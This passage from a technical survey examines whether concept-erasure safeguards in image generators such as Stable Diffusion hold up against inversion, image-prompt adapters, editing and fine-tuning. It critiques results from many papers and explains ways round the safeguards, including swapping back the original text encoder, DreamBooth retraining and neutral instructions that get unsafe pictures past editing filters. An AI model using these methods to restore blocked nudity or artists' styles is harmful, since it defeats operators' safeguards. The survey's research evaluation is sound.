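A successful edit should give a large ratio, because the erased concept would need much more unusual noise than before while ordinary photographs would not. A ratio near 1 means that the concept needs noise no more unusual than an ordinary photograph needs. The highest ratio in the main comparison was about 2.5, for parachutes under ESD. To show what successful erasure could look like, the paper gives an artificial example with a ratio of 43.

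The full results from Rusanovsky and colleagues include the unedited model, and this comparison is the most informative part.

| Concept | ESD | AdvUnlearn | Unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 1.45 | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Van Gogh | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1.76 |
| Church | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.06 |
| Parachute | 2.43 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 1.86 | 1.84 | 1.98 |
| Tench (a fish) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

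The edits barely changed the ratio, which for churches and garbage trucks was slightly higher in the unedited model than in either edited model. The 2.43 for parachutes also mostly reflects the pictures, because the unedited model already had a ratio of 2.17. Reconstruction quality was nearly the same too. For nudity, all eight edited models scored within about 0.2 decibels of the unedited one on a standard measure of how closely two pictures match.

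Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude from this that the edited models have kept the concepts. But inversion might be powerful enough to reproduce almost any picture, in which case it would give the same result even if the concepts had been removed. To check this, they cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The model reproduced the shuffled picture badly, at 15 decibels (they count 25 or more as high quality), so inversion doesn't work equally well on everything. However, a shuffled picture is unlike any photograph, while a church is made of walls, windows and sky that the edited model still has to draw for other prompts. The check doesn't show how well inversion would reproduce a realistic picture of something the model had never learned.

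The likelihood measure also has a weakness. It depends only on the sum of the squared numbers in a grid, so rearranging them doesn't change the score. A grid containing a faint outline of a church can score exactly the same as pure static. A good score means only that the numbers have a normal overall size, not that random sampling would ever produce that arrangement.

The ratio can also hide broad damage to a model. EraseDiff, another method tested, disturbed everything, ordinary photographs most of all. Noise inverted from those photographs was nearly 14 times as far from random noise as in the unedited model. Yet EraseDiff scored only 0.54 for nudity, which looks like a complete failure to erase.

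Rusanovsky and colleagues also found 1,000 well-separated grids of starting noise from which a model edited with ESD reproduced the same picture of a garbage truck. This makes it impractical to block a picture by blocking its starting noise. The result doesn't answer the objection, though, because they had fitted every grid to that picture.

A much more direct test would compare the edited model with one trained from scratch on data without the concept. If embeddings, half-made images and inverted noise produced the concept equally well in both models, recovery would not be evidence that the edited model had retained it. If they mostly failed on the model trained without the concept, the objection would be much weaker. For nudity, Stable Diffusion 2.1 is only a rough substitute for such a model because its training data was incompletely filtered. Tests by retraining need the same comparison.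 *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) takes recovery after brief retraining as a sign that UCE and ESD only suppress a concept, but retraining on a few pictures also teaches the concept.

The purpose of a safeguard determines how much it matters whether the missing information came from the model's weights or from the user's file. Someone who supplies a photograph and gets the same photograph back has gained nothing, whatever the model retains. A learned embedding, however, can produce new pictures in new scenes. For an operator trying to prevent those pictures, the source of the information makes little difference, but it matters a great deal for a claim that a model no longer contains an artist's style. Shi and colleagues leave open how much information about a concept survives an edit. The highest recovery rates can't settle that question because they come from the tests that supply the most information.

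## Image prompts and image editing

Uploading a picture is the most common way to give a generator information that the prompt leaves out. People supply a product photo and ask for a new background, or a portrait and ask for a cartoon version. Unlike textual inversion or latent inversion, this takes no technical skill. A safeguard in the text pathway has little effect on content that comes from the picture, although the accompanying text can considerably change how much effect it has.

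### How an image-prompt adapter works

Stable Diffusion's early versions take only text as an instruction. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, gave them image prompts without changing any of the model's own weights. Their adapter works in four steps:

1. A CLIP image encoder, the counterpart of the CLIP text encoder, turns the reference picture into one vector that represents its content and style.
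2. A small trained network turns that vector into four, each as long as a text vector.
3. In each of the U-Net's 16 cross-attention layers, two new matrices, W′_K and W′_V, compute keys K′ and values V′ from the four vectors.
4. The layer adds what it reads from the picture to what it reads from the text.

The output of each layer is then

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V + λ · softmax(QK′ᵀ / √d) · V′

The first term is the ordinary text attention, and λ sets the weight of the picture. At λ = 0, the model behaves as if it had no adapter. The adapter adds about 22 million parameters, which Ye and colleagues trained on roughly 10 million captioned pictures.

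SafeText, AdvUnlearn and UCE all act through K and V, which appear only in the first term, so they don't change the second term for a given Q. The new matrices start as copies of W_K and W_V, but later edits to the originals don't change the copies. ESD-x is a partial exception because it also trains W_Q, and both terms use the same Q.

The edit can still act indirectly. Q comes from the unfinished picture, which the text term helps to shape, so an edited model may arrive at later layers and steps with a different Q. This influence is probably weakest when the prompt is empty, since the guided prediction then becomes

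e(x, empty, no picture) + s[e(x, empty, picture) − e(x, empty, no picture)]

Both predictions use the same text vectors, so the bracket contains only the difference that the picture makes, and guidance multiplies that difference. An edit that responds to a concept's name is not triggered here, because the text does not contain the name.

Some earlier adapters joined the picture's vectors to the text vectors and sent both through W_K and W_V, so UCE's edits to those weights would have affected both. Ye and colleagues trained an adapter of this kind for comparison, and its pictures were worse and less like the reference than those from their own design, which happens to avoid the weights that UCE edits.

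Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) found in *Mind the Trojan Horse* that image-prompt adapters can carry unsafe content past text-based checks. One such adapter, trained once on Stable Diffusion 1.5, also works in version 1.4 and in three community models derived from 1.5. It would probably work in an edited copy of version 1.4 too.

The formula predicts that a removed concept can return through an adapter, but not how often. There is little published data on recovery rates for ESD, UCE or AdvUnlearn with an adapter attached, and even *M-ErasureBench* has no test with image prompts.

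### Editing pictures with a safeguarded model

The closest measurements come from image editing. In *ACE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used several methods to erase cartoon characters such as Pikachu and Mickey Mouse from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one character per model. They then gave each model pictures of the erased character, generated with Stable Diffusion 3, and asked for small changes such as adding sunglasses, without naming the character. They used LEDITS++ for the editing.

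In the table, the match is the CLIP score between the resulting picture and the character's name, so a lower score means the safeguard worked better. The last column gives the LPIPS distance between the supplied picture and the edited one.

| Model | Match when prompted | Match after editing | Change to the supplied picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.063 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.042 |
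| MACE | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.056 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.066 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.011 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.168 |

AdvUnlearn was best at resisting prompts that named the erased concept. When the input was a picture and an instruction that didn't name the concept, ESD, MACE, RECE and AdvUnlearn all scored about the same as the unedited model.

AdvUnlearn failed in an odd way, though. It hardly changed the pictures, so the user mostly got back what they had supplied. The same happened with characters that the edit was supposed to leave alone, where the change was 0.010. That looks like broad damage to the model's ability to edit pictures, and a user gains little from it. MACE and RECE failed more clearly, because they changed the pictures about as much as the unedited model did and the character stayed.

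Two other tests show how much the result depends on the text. One used MasaCtrl, an editing tool that changes a subject's pose, with instructions that did name the character. The match fell from 0.312 for the unedited model to 0.245 for AdvUnlearn and 0.238 for RECE, but barely changed for ESD and MACE. MasaCtrl and LEDITS++ work differently, so the wording may not account for the whole difference in results.

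In the other test, the unwanted content came only from the text. Wang and colleagues gave an inpainting model, which redraws a masked area, 200 pictures of men and women with instructions for changing them. Some instructions requested nudity, and some were adversarial. NudeNet counted an average of 30 exposures per 100 pictures before the model changed them. The count rose to 81.2 with the unedited model but only to 37.5 with AdvUnlearn's encoder, which therefore prevented about 85% of the added exposures. This result is expected, because an encoder edit can work on a picture-editing task if the harmful part of the request arrives as text.

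ACE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, also trains the unconditional prediction. Its target is

e(x, empty) + η[e(x, c) − e(x, empty)]

This moves the unconditional prediction towards the erased concept. Guidance at a scale of 7.5 multiplies that prediction by −6.5, so with the usual setting of η = 3, the guided result moves away from the concept by 19.5 times the bracketed difference. This happens whatever the instruction is, as long as the prompted prediction doesn't also move towards the concept. An extra loss term holds the prompted prediction in place for related characters.

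The protection is incomplete. ACE's match after editing is 0.274, well above the 0.175 it gets with prompts. The protection also depends on guidance comparing two different predictions. An empty prompt leaves only the unconditional prediction, which is biased towards the concept. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it by subtracting the direction of a randomly chosen related concept during training. Their editing tests all include some text, so they don't show how well ACE would work on inverted noise with an empty prompt. VisualErase avoids the problem by training the unconditional prediction away from the concept.

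### When text and images share weights

Newer editing models take the reference image as tokens alongside the text tokens, and a single-stream transformer such as Z-Image processes both with the same weights. Editing those weights could in principle affect a concept whether the user supplies it as text or as an image.

In *Z-Erase*, Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) applied existing erasure methods directly to the shared matrices in Z-Image, and the model then produced noise. They attribute this to the same weights handling both text and images, so that training to suppress a word also disturbs image generation.

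Their solution restores the separation. They train a small addition, ΔW, to each shared matrix W and apply it only to text tokens:

text tokens: X_text · (W + ΔW)

image tokens: X_image · W

When the edited weights apply only to text tokens, older erasure methods work on the model again. But a reference image would enter as image tokens, which would go through the original weights if the same rule applied. This is an inference about editing models, since Jiang and colleagues worked only on text-to-image generation. The edited text tokens would still take part in attention with the reference image and could influence the picture somewhat.

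The training objective supports the same conclusion. Z-Erase includes a term that keeps the unconditional prediction close to the original model's, to protect ordinary pictures, whereas ACE and VisualErase are designed to change that prediction. So far, the single-stream design hasn't given erasure a wider reach, although a gentler edit to the shared weights might.

### Screening the reference image

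An operator can check the uploaded picture before passing it to the generator. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well deployed systems do this. It pairs each of 660 pictures, half of them unsafe, with nine instructions that are neutral ("adjust the brightness"), protective ("blur anything sensitive") or harmful. The table gives refusal rates for Google's gemini-2.5-flash-image and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini.

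| Instruction | Gemini, safe picture | Gemini, unsafe picture | GPT, safe picture | GPT, unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 10.6% | 24.2% | 6.8% | 22.4% |
| Protective | 11.2% | 20.2% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Harmful | 86.9% | 87.3% | 81.5% | 81.7% |

Both systems react strongly to the instruction but only weakly to the picture, which makes almost no difference when the instruction is harmful. Even the response to text looks shallow in places. OpenAI's system refused one harmful instruction every time but accepted another 33% of the time, though a moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky.

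Yang and colleagues chose the unsafe pictures that OpenAI's moderation tool scored highest in each category. OpenAI's editing system still accepted more than three quarters of them when they came with a neutral instruction.

Sexual pictures are the main exception. Across all nine instructions, Gemini accepted 24.4% of requests with unsafe sexual pictures and 65.2% of those with safe pictures in the same category. OpenAI's figures were 14.8% and 60.4%. For hateful pictures, OpenAI's system accepted requests with unsafe pictures slightly more often than those with safe ones (68.1% against 65.9%). Screening a reference image is clearly feasible where good classifiers exist, and nudity detectors are far more developed than detectors for hate, which depends heavily on context.

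These figures count systems' decisions to accept or refuse a request. Agreeing to brighten a violent photograph may not be a mistake, especially if the photograph is news, and Yang and colleagues say the right response is debatable. *UniSAFE* (2026) scores editing in a way that is more useful to an operator. Its evaluator sees the original picture, the instruction and the edited picture, and bases its verdict on what the edited picture shows.

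Screening only the uploaded picture also can't catch a harmless photograph paired with a harmful instruction. The inpainting test with ACE started with pictures of ordinary people, so a check on the uploads would have let most of them through.

None of the pictures in Yang and colleagues' benchmark was designed to defeat a screen. *Concept Corrector* (2025) describes a defence that erases concepts during generation and works from images instead of prompts. The paper tests it against adversarial inpainting images from MMA-Diffusion, an existing attack, and reports better protection than the methods it was compared with. Images designed specifically to defeat Concept Corrector might get past it more often.

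A detector inside the denoiser might cover both text and image prompts. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the denoiser's internal activations with and without the prompt at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and stop the run if the difference looks unsafe. Across five generators, including Z-Image, the detector caught an average of 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate. With an image-prompt adapter, the same comparison would include the picture's contribution, because the prediction made without the prompt also leaves out the picture. But Li and colleagues fitted and tested the detector only on text prompts.

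### Changing the image encoder

An image-prompt adapter depends on its image encoder just as a text prompt depends on the text encoder, so developers can put a safeguard there too. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) retrained both of CLIP's encoders together on 165,000 sets of data, each containing a harmless photograph, its caption, an unsafe rewording of the caption and a generated picture to match the rewording.

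Write φ for the original image encoder, φ′ for the retrained one, v for a harmless picture and v\* for its unsafe partner. Two of the terms that training minimises are

−cos(φ′(v\*), φ(v)) and −cos(φ′(v), φ(v))

Safe-CLIP trains its image encoder with two loss terms. The first moves an unsafe picture's vector to where the original encoder put the vector of its harmless counterpart, and the second keeps the vectors of harmless pictures in place. The text encoder has matching terms, and further terms apply the same two constraints between pictures and captions. Unlike SafeText, Safe-CLIP gives every unsafe input a target vector. If an image-prompt adapter used this encoder, a violent reference picture would ideally produce the vectors of a peaceful scene with the same layout.

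Poppi and colleagues tested the text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The share of images that classifiers flagged as unsafe fell from 35.7% to 22.2% on the I2P prompts, and from 26.2% to 3.6% on their own test prompts. Their main tests of the image encoder covered search and captioning, not image-prompted generation. When they put the image encoder into LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, the share of unsafe captions for real nude photographs fell from 62.6% to 26.7%. That is a useful reduction, but much of the unsafe content evidently still gets through the encoder.

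Safe-CLIP also classifies ordinary pictures much less accurately than the original CLIP. *SafeR-CLIP* (Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues, 2025) reports average accuracy across 11 image collections of 74.3% for CLIP and 52.2% for Safe-CLIP. This loss would presumably make Safe-CLIP poorly suited to encoding reference images.

Yousaf and colleagues trace part of the loss in accuracy to badly matched pairs. For example, one unsafe caption about a gun on a table near a child was paired with a harmless caption about a cake. Their version maps each unsafe input to the closest harmless caption in the collection, which moves the vectors less. Accuracy recovered to 60.2%. In their own run of the captioning test, 25.4% of captions for nude photographs were unsafe, compared with 31.5% for Safe-CLIP and 75.5% for the original encoder.

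The main experiments in both papers use real or generated unsafe pictures, not pictures designed to defeat the retrained encoder. There are also practical obstacles to using either encoder in an adapter. The main version of IP-Adapter uses a larger CLIP encoder than the one Poppi and colleagues mainly worked on, so an operator would have to retrain either the adapter or the encoder. A more detailed version of IP-Adapter reads features from the encoder's second-to-last layer, while Safe-CLIP's objective applies to the final vector. The redirection might carry over to the earlier layer, but the objective doesn't require it.

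Adversarial training makes an encoder more robust. A program looks for small changes to a picture that would greatly alter its vector, and the encoder learns to give nearly the same vector anyway. Chen and colleagues put such an encoder into IP-Adapter and found that it helped against the kind of attack they studied. A robust encoder doesn't help with openly unsafe pictures, because it represents them as faithfully as any others. Safe-CLIP is meant for those pictures, so the two methods could complement each other if training for one didn't undo the other.

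*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) describes adversarial training for CLIP's text encoder, for use with robust image encoders. The training hardens each encoder separately, and the paper leaves open whether someone could defeat the pair by altering a prompt and an image together. That question applies to image-prompt adapters, which accept both at once.

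## Adapters, further training and replaced encoders

Using a reference picture doesn't change the generator's weights, but people who download a model often do change them by training it further, for example to draw their own dog or imitate a company's house style. This training often removes safeguards stored in the weights, even when nobody intended it to.

### Low-rank adapters and DreamBooth

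The usual tool is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of changing a weight matrix W directly, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product:

W_active = W + α · B · A

If W has n rows and d columns, B is n by r and A is r by d, where the rank r is small. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, training adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The user can change the strength α after training, and at α = 0 the adapter has no effect.

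DreamBooth, a method for personal fine-tuning, ties a rare word to a handful of pictures and usually changes the model's own weights. Its loss has one part for the user's pictures and another for ordinary pictures of the same kind of subject, so that a model trained on one dog can still draw other dogs. People also train LoRAs with DreamBooth's loss.

A few examples go a long way because the model can already draw light, fur, metal and perspective. The erasure may also be a small change in itself. UCE's formula shows how small. Subtracting the old matrix from the new one gives

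W_new − W_old = [Σ_edit (v_i − W_old c_i) c_iᵀ] · (Σ_edit c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_keep c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

Each erased vector c_i contributes a rank-one matrix to the change in each W, so erasing a single vector makes a change of the lowest rank a LoRA can have. In the earlier example, the edit adds (−1, 1) to the first column and leaves the rest unchanged. An adapter that cancels the edit therefore always exists, but whether training finds it depends on the pictures and captions used.

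*An Illusion of Unlearning?* describes a related weakness in classifiers, networks that sort their input into categories. Many unlearning methods seemed to work on these networks mainly because the last layer no longer matched the features that the earlier layers still produced.

### Retraining on the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang erased ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD and UCE. They then retrained the edited models, either with DreamBooth on pictures of the erased concept or by reversing ESD's training to steer the model towards the concept. The table shows how often a standard classifier recognised the object, averaged over the ten objects.

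| Erasure method | Unedited model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 76.68% | 46.98% |
| UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 48.80% | 58.25% |

In a timing test with one object, DreamBooth took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card and reversed ESD about six.

The practical result is clear enough, but Liu and Zhang's conclusion that the edits only suppressed the concepts is less certain. Reversed ESD trains toward a model's predictions. The paper's formula appears to take these predictions from the original, unedited model, although the text elsewhere describes them as signals within the erased one. If they come from the original model, the training copies the concept back in, and one would expect a recovery rate close to the original's.

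DreamBooth's results also look at least partly like new learning. After UCE erasure and DreamBooth retraining, chain saws reached 98.50%, above the unedited model's 77.25%, while golf balls fell from 68.50% after erasure to 15.00% after retraining. Lifting a block would not, by itself, produce either result. For Caravaggio's style after ESD, the CLIP similarity rose to 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the unedited model. A good match between a picture and its caption normally scores around 0.3, so the 0.971 probably comes from a different comparison from the one the paper describes.

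### A model trained almost without art

To tell whether a model is relearning a concept or learning it for the first time, researchers need to compare it with a model that has never seen the concept. For painters' styles, a generator from *Opt-In Art* comes close. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) gave it the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained it on 9.11 million photographs. Before training, they removed pictures whose captions mentioned art, then pictures that CLIP matched with art-related words. In a hand check of 10,000 pictures, the number containing artwork fell from 315 to about 70. Those that remained were mostly sculptures, logos and installations, and none were paintings. They estimate that about a third of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training pictures contain art. For the text encoder they used BERT, a language model trained only on text, because CLIP had already learned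 from pictures of paintings.

They then trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings. People rated the restyled versions of existing pictures about as highly as those made by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of adapter. For new pictures, 76.2% preferred the photograph-trained model with its adapter to Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name.

A model with almost no exposure to art can learn Van Gogh's style from a few dozen paintings, so an edited model's ability to relearn it from that many is weak evidence that it had kept the style. This may not apply to objects. A style is largely colour and texture, which photographs also contain, but the shape of an unfamiliar machine could be harder to learn.

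The experiment also shows that filtering the training data doesn't protect an artist's style from someone who has the paintings and can train an adapter. Filtering did make StyleAligned, which copies the style of a reference picture during generation without any training, much less effective. Its score for similarity to the artist's real work was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.22 on the photograph-trained model. Filtering therefore seems to constrain image prompts in a way that editing the text pathway can't.

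Developers cannot use filtering to repair a model that is already public. Filtering may also reduce image quality. Ren and colleagues' model drew everyday scenes less well than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with an FID on COCO of 23.60 against 12.54. However, it was trained on 9 million pictures instead of 600 million, which may explain much of the gap.

Pan, Gao and colleagues report in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning* that malicious fine-tuning can still make a model produce harmful content after unlearning or data cleaning.

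### When the training is harmless

Retraining on the erased concept takes intent. A more awkward problem for developers is that concepts also return after training on something else.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, erased the concept of golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the edited model on ten other subjects in turn, from golf clubs and tennis balls to yoga mats and piano keyboards. For each subject, they made eight training passes over 50 pictures. They generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 3 and used a classifier to remove any that contained a golf ball.

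When the researchers then prompted for golf balls, the share of images with recognisable ones had risen from 0% to 54% for ESD-u and from 0% to 46% for SalUn. The increase was smaller for MACE (0% to 15%), UCE (1% to 11%) and Receler (0% to 4%). Nudity returned more readily, rising from 24% to 73% for ESD, from 16% to 70% for MACE, and from 0% to 61% for Receler, whose adversarial training had protected it well against optimised prompts.

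Some of the training subjects were close to the erased one. For Van Gogh, the ten subjects included Impressionism, Expressionism and "vivid and expressive landscape", from which the model could learn much of his style without seeing his name. This explanation fits the golf-ball result less well.

In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues chose their training subjects at random from the same broad category as the erased content. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained the model on pictures of other celebrities. The table shows how often the erased content appeared before and after that training, for five of the seven methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

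| Method | 100 celebrities | Three kinds of object | Iron Man | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 0% → 10.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 36.7% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| SalUn | 36.3% → 93.9% | 83.1% → 91.3% | 0% → 10.0% | 84.0% → 87.2% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 10.0% → 26.7% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 0% → 0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

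UCE's results hardly changed, although its edit is among the easiest to undo deliberately. Its figure for unsafe content was stable partly because the edit had removed so little to begin with. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the edit lasts because it maps the erased concept directly to a more general one, such as a named celebrity to "a person".

The way training changes a text-reading matrix offers another explanation. If a caption contains the text vector c, one step of plain gradient descent changes W by a multiple of g cᵀ, where g is the error signal at the layer's output. The response to the erased vector c_e then changes by a multiple of

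g · (cᵀ c_e)

This is zero when the two text vectors are at right angles, and small when they have little in common. UCE's edit for a celebrity's name mostly changes the model's response to that name's vector, so training on captions about other people barely touches it. This argument holds only roughly, because common optimisers rescale each weight's change separately. ESD also changes weights that process the picture itself, and every training picture passes through those, whatever its caption. DreamBooth gets round UCE's protection by supplying pictures of the concept and a new word to attach them to.

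UCE's resistance has limits. In George and colleagues' test of UCE, the share of recognisable Van Gogh pictures rose from 31% to 53%. Suriyakumar and colleagues found that, after further training, models edited with UCE and other methods could draw erased objects without being prompted to, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. For ESD, the problem grew with the number of concepts erased.

They also analyse a simplified, linear diffusion model in which the erasure was perfect. They show that later training pulls the weights back towards the erased concept with a strength of at least

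2 · √(1 − a_t) · √γ

Here a_t is the proportion of picture to noise, as before, and γ is the concept's overlap with the training direction that overlaps it least. They conclude that some return is inevitable whenever there is any overlap. The analysis helps explain how a concept can return, but the bound doesn't quite support that conclusion. If even one training direction misses the concept completely, γ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. This always happens when the training covers more independent directions than the concept does, as a varied set of pictures probably would.

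*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks safeguards against an "unintentional attacker", someone who fine-tunes a protected model on harmless pictures and weakens its safeguard by accident. A LoRA did less damage than full fine-tuning to most methods that were robust at the start, while methods that were weak at the start failed either way. The paper's examples of unsafe pictures after harmless training include some from AdvUnlearn and STEREO, two of the strongest methods on text prompts. Fine-tuning can change how the denoiser responds to an edited encoder's vectors even when the encoder itself is unchanged.

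Their robustness score is 1 / (1 + exp(Δ)), where Δ is the rise in harmful output after training. A safeguard that loses nothing therefore scores 0.5, not 1, and the scores are more useful for ranking methods than for measuring how much protection survives.

### Safeguards built to survive training

One response is to prepare for the later training in advance. An early example is IMMA, short for "immunizing models against malicious adaptation", which Zheng and Yeh (2023), in *IMMA*, designed for developers to apply before they release a model. It solves two problems, one inside the other:

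choose θ to maximise L(θ, φ\*), where φ\* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

Here θ stands for the released weights, φ for whatever a later user trains, and L for the error on pictures of the unwanted concept. The inner problem simulates a user training an adapter, and the outer problem changes the released weights so that this training works badly. IMMA takes a single training step on the inner problem and carries the result over to the next round, because solving it fully each time would take too long.

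Zheng and Yeh applied IMMA to models from which ESD had erased an object, then trained a LoRA on 20 new pictures of that object. The training raised the average share of images in which the object was recognisable from 1.3% to 45.5% without IMMA, but only to 2.2% with it.

These figures were measured after only three passes over the 20 pictures. The longest runs had 20 passes, and IMMA kept its advantage for painters' styles throughout. That is still a modest amount of training, and someone who wanted the concept back could use more pictures and train for longer.

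IMMA also damaged the model. The share of recognisable pictures of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3%, and in the model protected against garbage trucks it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this limitation. *GIFT* (2025) presents an immunisation method that is explicitly designed to retain safe concepts.

IMMA's protection also depended on how the user trained the model. In tests with personal objects such as a purse or a motorbike, it reduced the similarity between the generated and real object by an average of 36.55% for textual inversion, but only 11.97% for DreamBooth. For two of the ten objects, the immunised model learned better with DreamBooth than the ordinary one.

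Later work pays more attention to further training that undoes unlearning by accident. *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading unlearning methods largely lose their effect even after training on entirely benign pictures. It proposes ResAlign, an unlearning method intended to withstand such training better.

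An operator who fine-tunes models for customers has a simpler option. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) puts the safeguard in a separate LoRA, removes it during the customer's training, and reattaches it afterwards, so the training can't degrade the safeguard's weights. This depends on whoever runs the training reattaching the LoRA, so it doesn't stop anyone who chooses to leave it off.

*Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar, 2026) makes the strongest claims about harmful adapters. It describes its method as intrinsically robust and says that it ensures the safety of deployed models. The method changes no weights. At each denoising step, it reads the model's attention patterns and scores them with a small classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples. It then shifts the attention away from the unsafe patterns and repeats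 the step.

They tested it on FLUX.1-dev with a ready-made adapter of about 200 million parameters, trained to produce explicit pictures. The table shows the share of pictures that each of two judges rated unsafe.

| FLUX.1-dev with the adapter | NudeNet, I2P prompts | NudeNet, SneakyPrompt | Vision-language model, I2P | Vision-language model, SneakyPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 56.3% | 81.5% | 8.1% | 60.0% |
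| ESD | 59.4% | 81.0% | 9.8% | 59.0% |
| UCE | 53.8% | 75.0% | 9.0% | 56.0% |
| Introspective Attention Modulation | 39.6% | 70.5% | 1.7% | 48.0% |

ESD and UCE made almost no difference once the adapter was in place. Introspective Attention Modulation did better on every measure, but the more lenient judge still rated about half the pictures from SneakyPrompt's optimised prompts as unsafe.

The main results also involve only one adapter, which nobody had trained to get past this safeguard. Azam and colleagues mention that someone could learn to evade the attention classifier, but they leave that problem to future work. Because the safeguard acts only while the model is generating, anyone who runs the model can leave the safeguard out. It could suit a service that accepts its customers' adapters but controls the rest of the software.

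### Moving and restoring a text encoder

Zhang and colleagues moved AdvUnlearn's nudity-blocking encoder into other models, including the community models Protogen and DreamShaper, and attacked each combination with UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Model | Attack success, own encoder | Attack success, AdvUnlearn's encoder | FID, own encoder | FID, AdvUnlearn's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 100% | 21.13% | 16.70 | 19.34 |
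| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 95.74% | 16.20% | 16.86 | 19.27 |
| Protogen | 83.10% | 42.96% | 20.63 | 24.47 |
| DreamShaper | 90.14% | 61.27% | 23.01 | 27.40 |

The protection carried over completely to version 1.5, a close relative of 1.4, but was much weaker in the community models. On DreamShaper, the attack still succeeded more than half the time. AdvUnlearn trained the encoder against one particular denoiser, so the protection can weaken when a different denoiser responds differently to the same vectors.

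Because text encoders are interchangeable, the protected encoder can also be swapped out. The original CLIP encoder is public, so anyone with the weights of a model protected by AdvUnlearn can put it back and recover exactly the original model. This requires no training and doesn't reduce image quality, whereas even the shortest retraining needs example pictures.

UCE and ESD edit the denoiser, so their edits remain when a user replaces the text encoder. But a user can replace the denoiser too if the unedited version is public, as it is for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Tests on that model are useful for comparing methods, but most people who want the erased content can download the original. Edits to weights can protect a downloadable model much better if its developer has never released the unedited weights.

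Models with several encoders raise the question of what happens when a developer edits only one. SDXL joins the vectors from its two encoders end to end before the denoiser reads them. For each token, the key is then a sum:

W_K · (c_1 ; c_2) = W_K,1 · c_1 + W_K,2 · c_2

Here c_1 and c_2 are the two encoders' vectors, and W_K,1 and W_K,2 are the parts of the matrix that multiply them. Editing the first encoder changes only the first term. The values split in the same way. How much of the concept remains depends on how much the denoiser relies on each encoder, which the formula doesn't show.

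Editing only some of the encoders is less effective in other designs. Stable Diffusion 3's developers randomly left out individual encoders during training so that the model could work with any subset of its three, so an unedited encoder may be able to convey the concept alone. In FLUX.1, T5-XXL supplies a vector for each token, while CLIP supplies one summary vector for the whole prompt. Editing CLIP alone would therefore leave the detailed description intact.

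AdvUnlearn tested its encoder only in models with a single text encoder. SafeText tested SDXL, which has two, but measured only the whole system, so its results don't show what each encoder contributed. Finding out would take three versions of the same model, one with only the first encoder edited, one with only the second, and one with both, all tested on the same prompts.

Z-Image avoids the problem because its only encoder is Qwen3-4B. That model is also public, though, so an unedited copy would still be easy to find.

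## Experiments that move the safeguard elsewhere in the system

Editing the text encoder does not reduce what the denoiser can generate, and anyone who has downloaded the model can restore the original encoder. Researchers have therefore tried similar training on other parts of the model, as well as checks that examine the image during or after generation. Two comparisons of which part to train reached nearly opposite conclusions, largely because the researchers attacked their edited models in different ways.

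### Training the text encoder or the U-Net

Zhang and colleagues trained four versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase nudity. They trained either the U-Net or the text encoder, using either ESD's loss alone or AdvUnlearn's full objective. They then tested all four models with UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for prompts that revive erased content.

| Part trained | Objective | Attack success | FID |
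|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 16.70 |
| U-Net | ESD | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| Text encoder | ESD | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| U-Net | AdvUnlearn | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| Text encoder | AdvUnlearn | 21.13% | 19.34 |

The 3.52% is weak evidence that the safeguard works, because that model's FID of 59.10 means it draws everything badly, including nudity. The two AdvUnlearn models can be compared fairly because they draw ordinary scenes about equally well. The attack succeeded a third as often against the encoder version as against the other.

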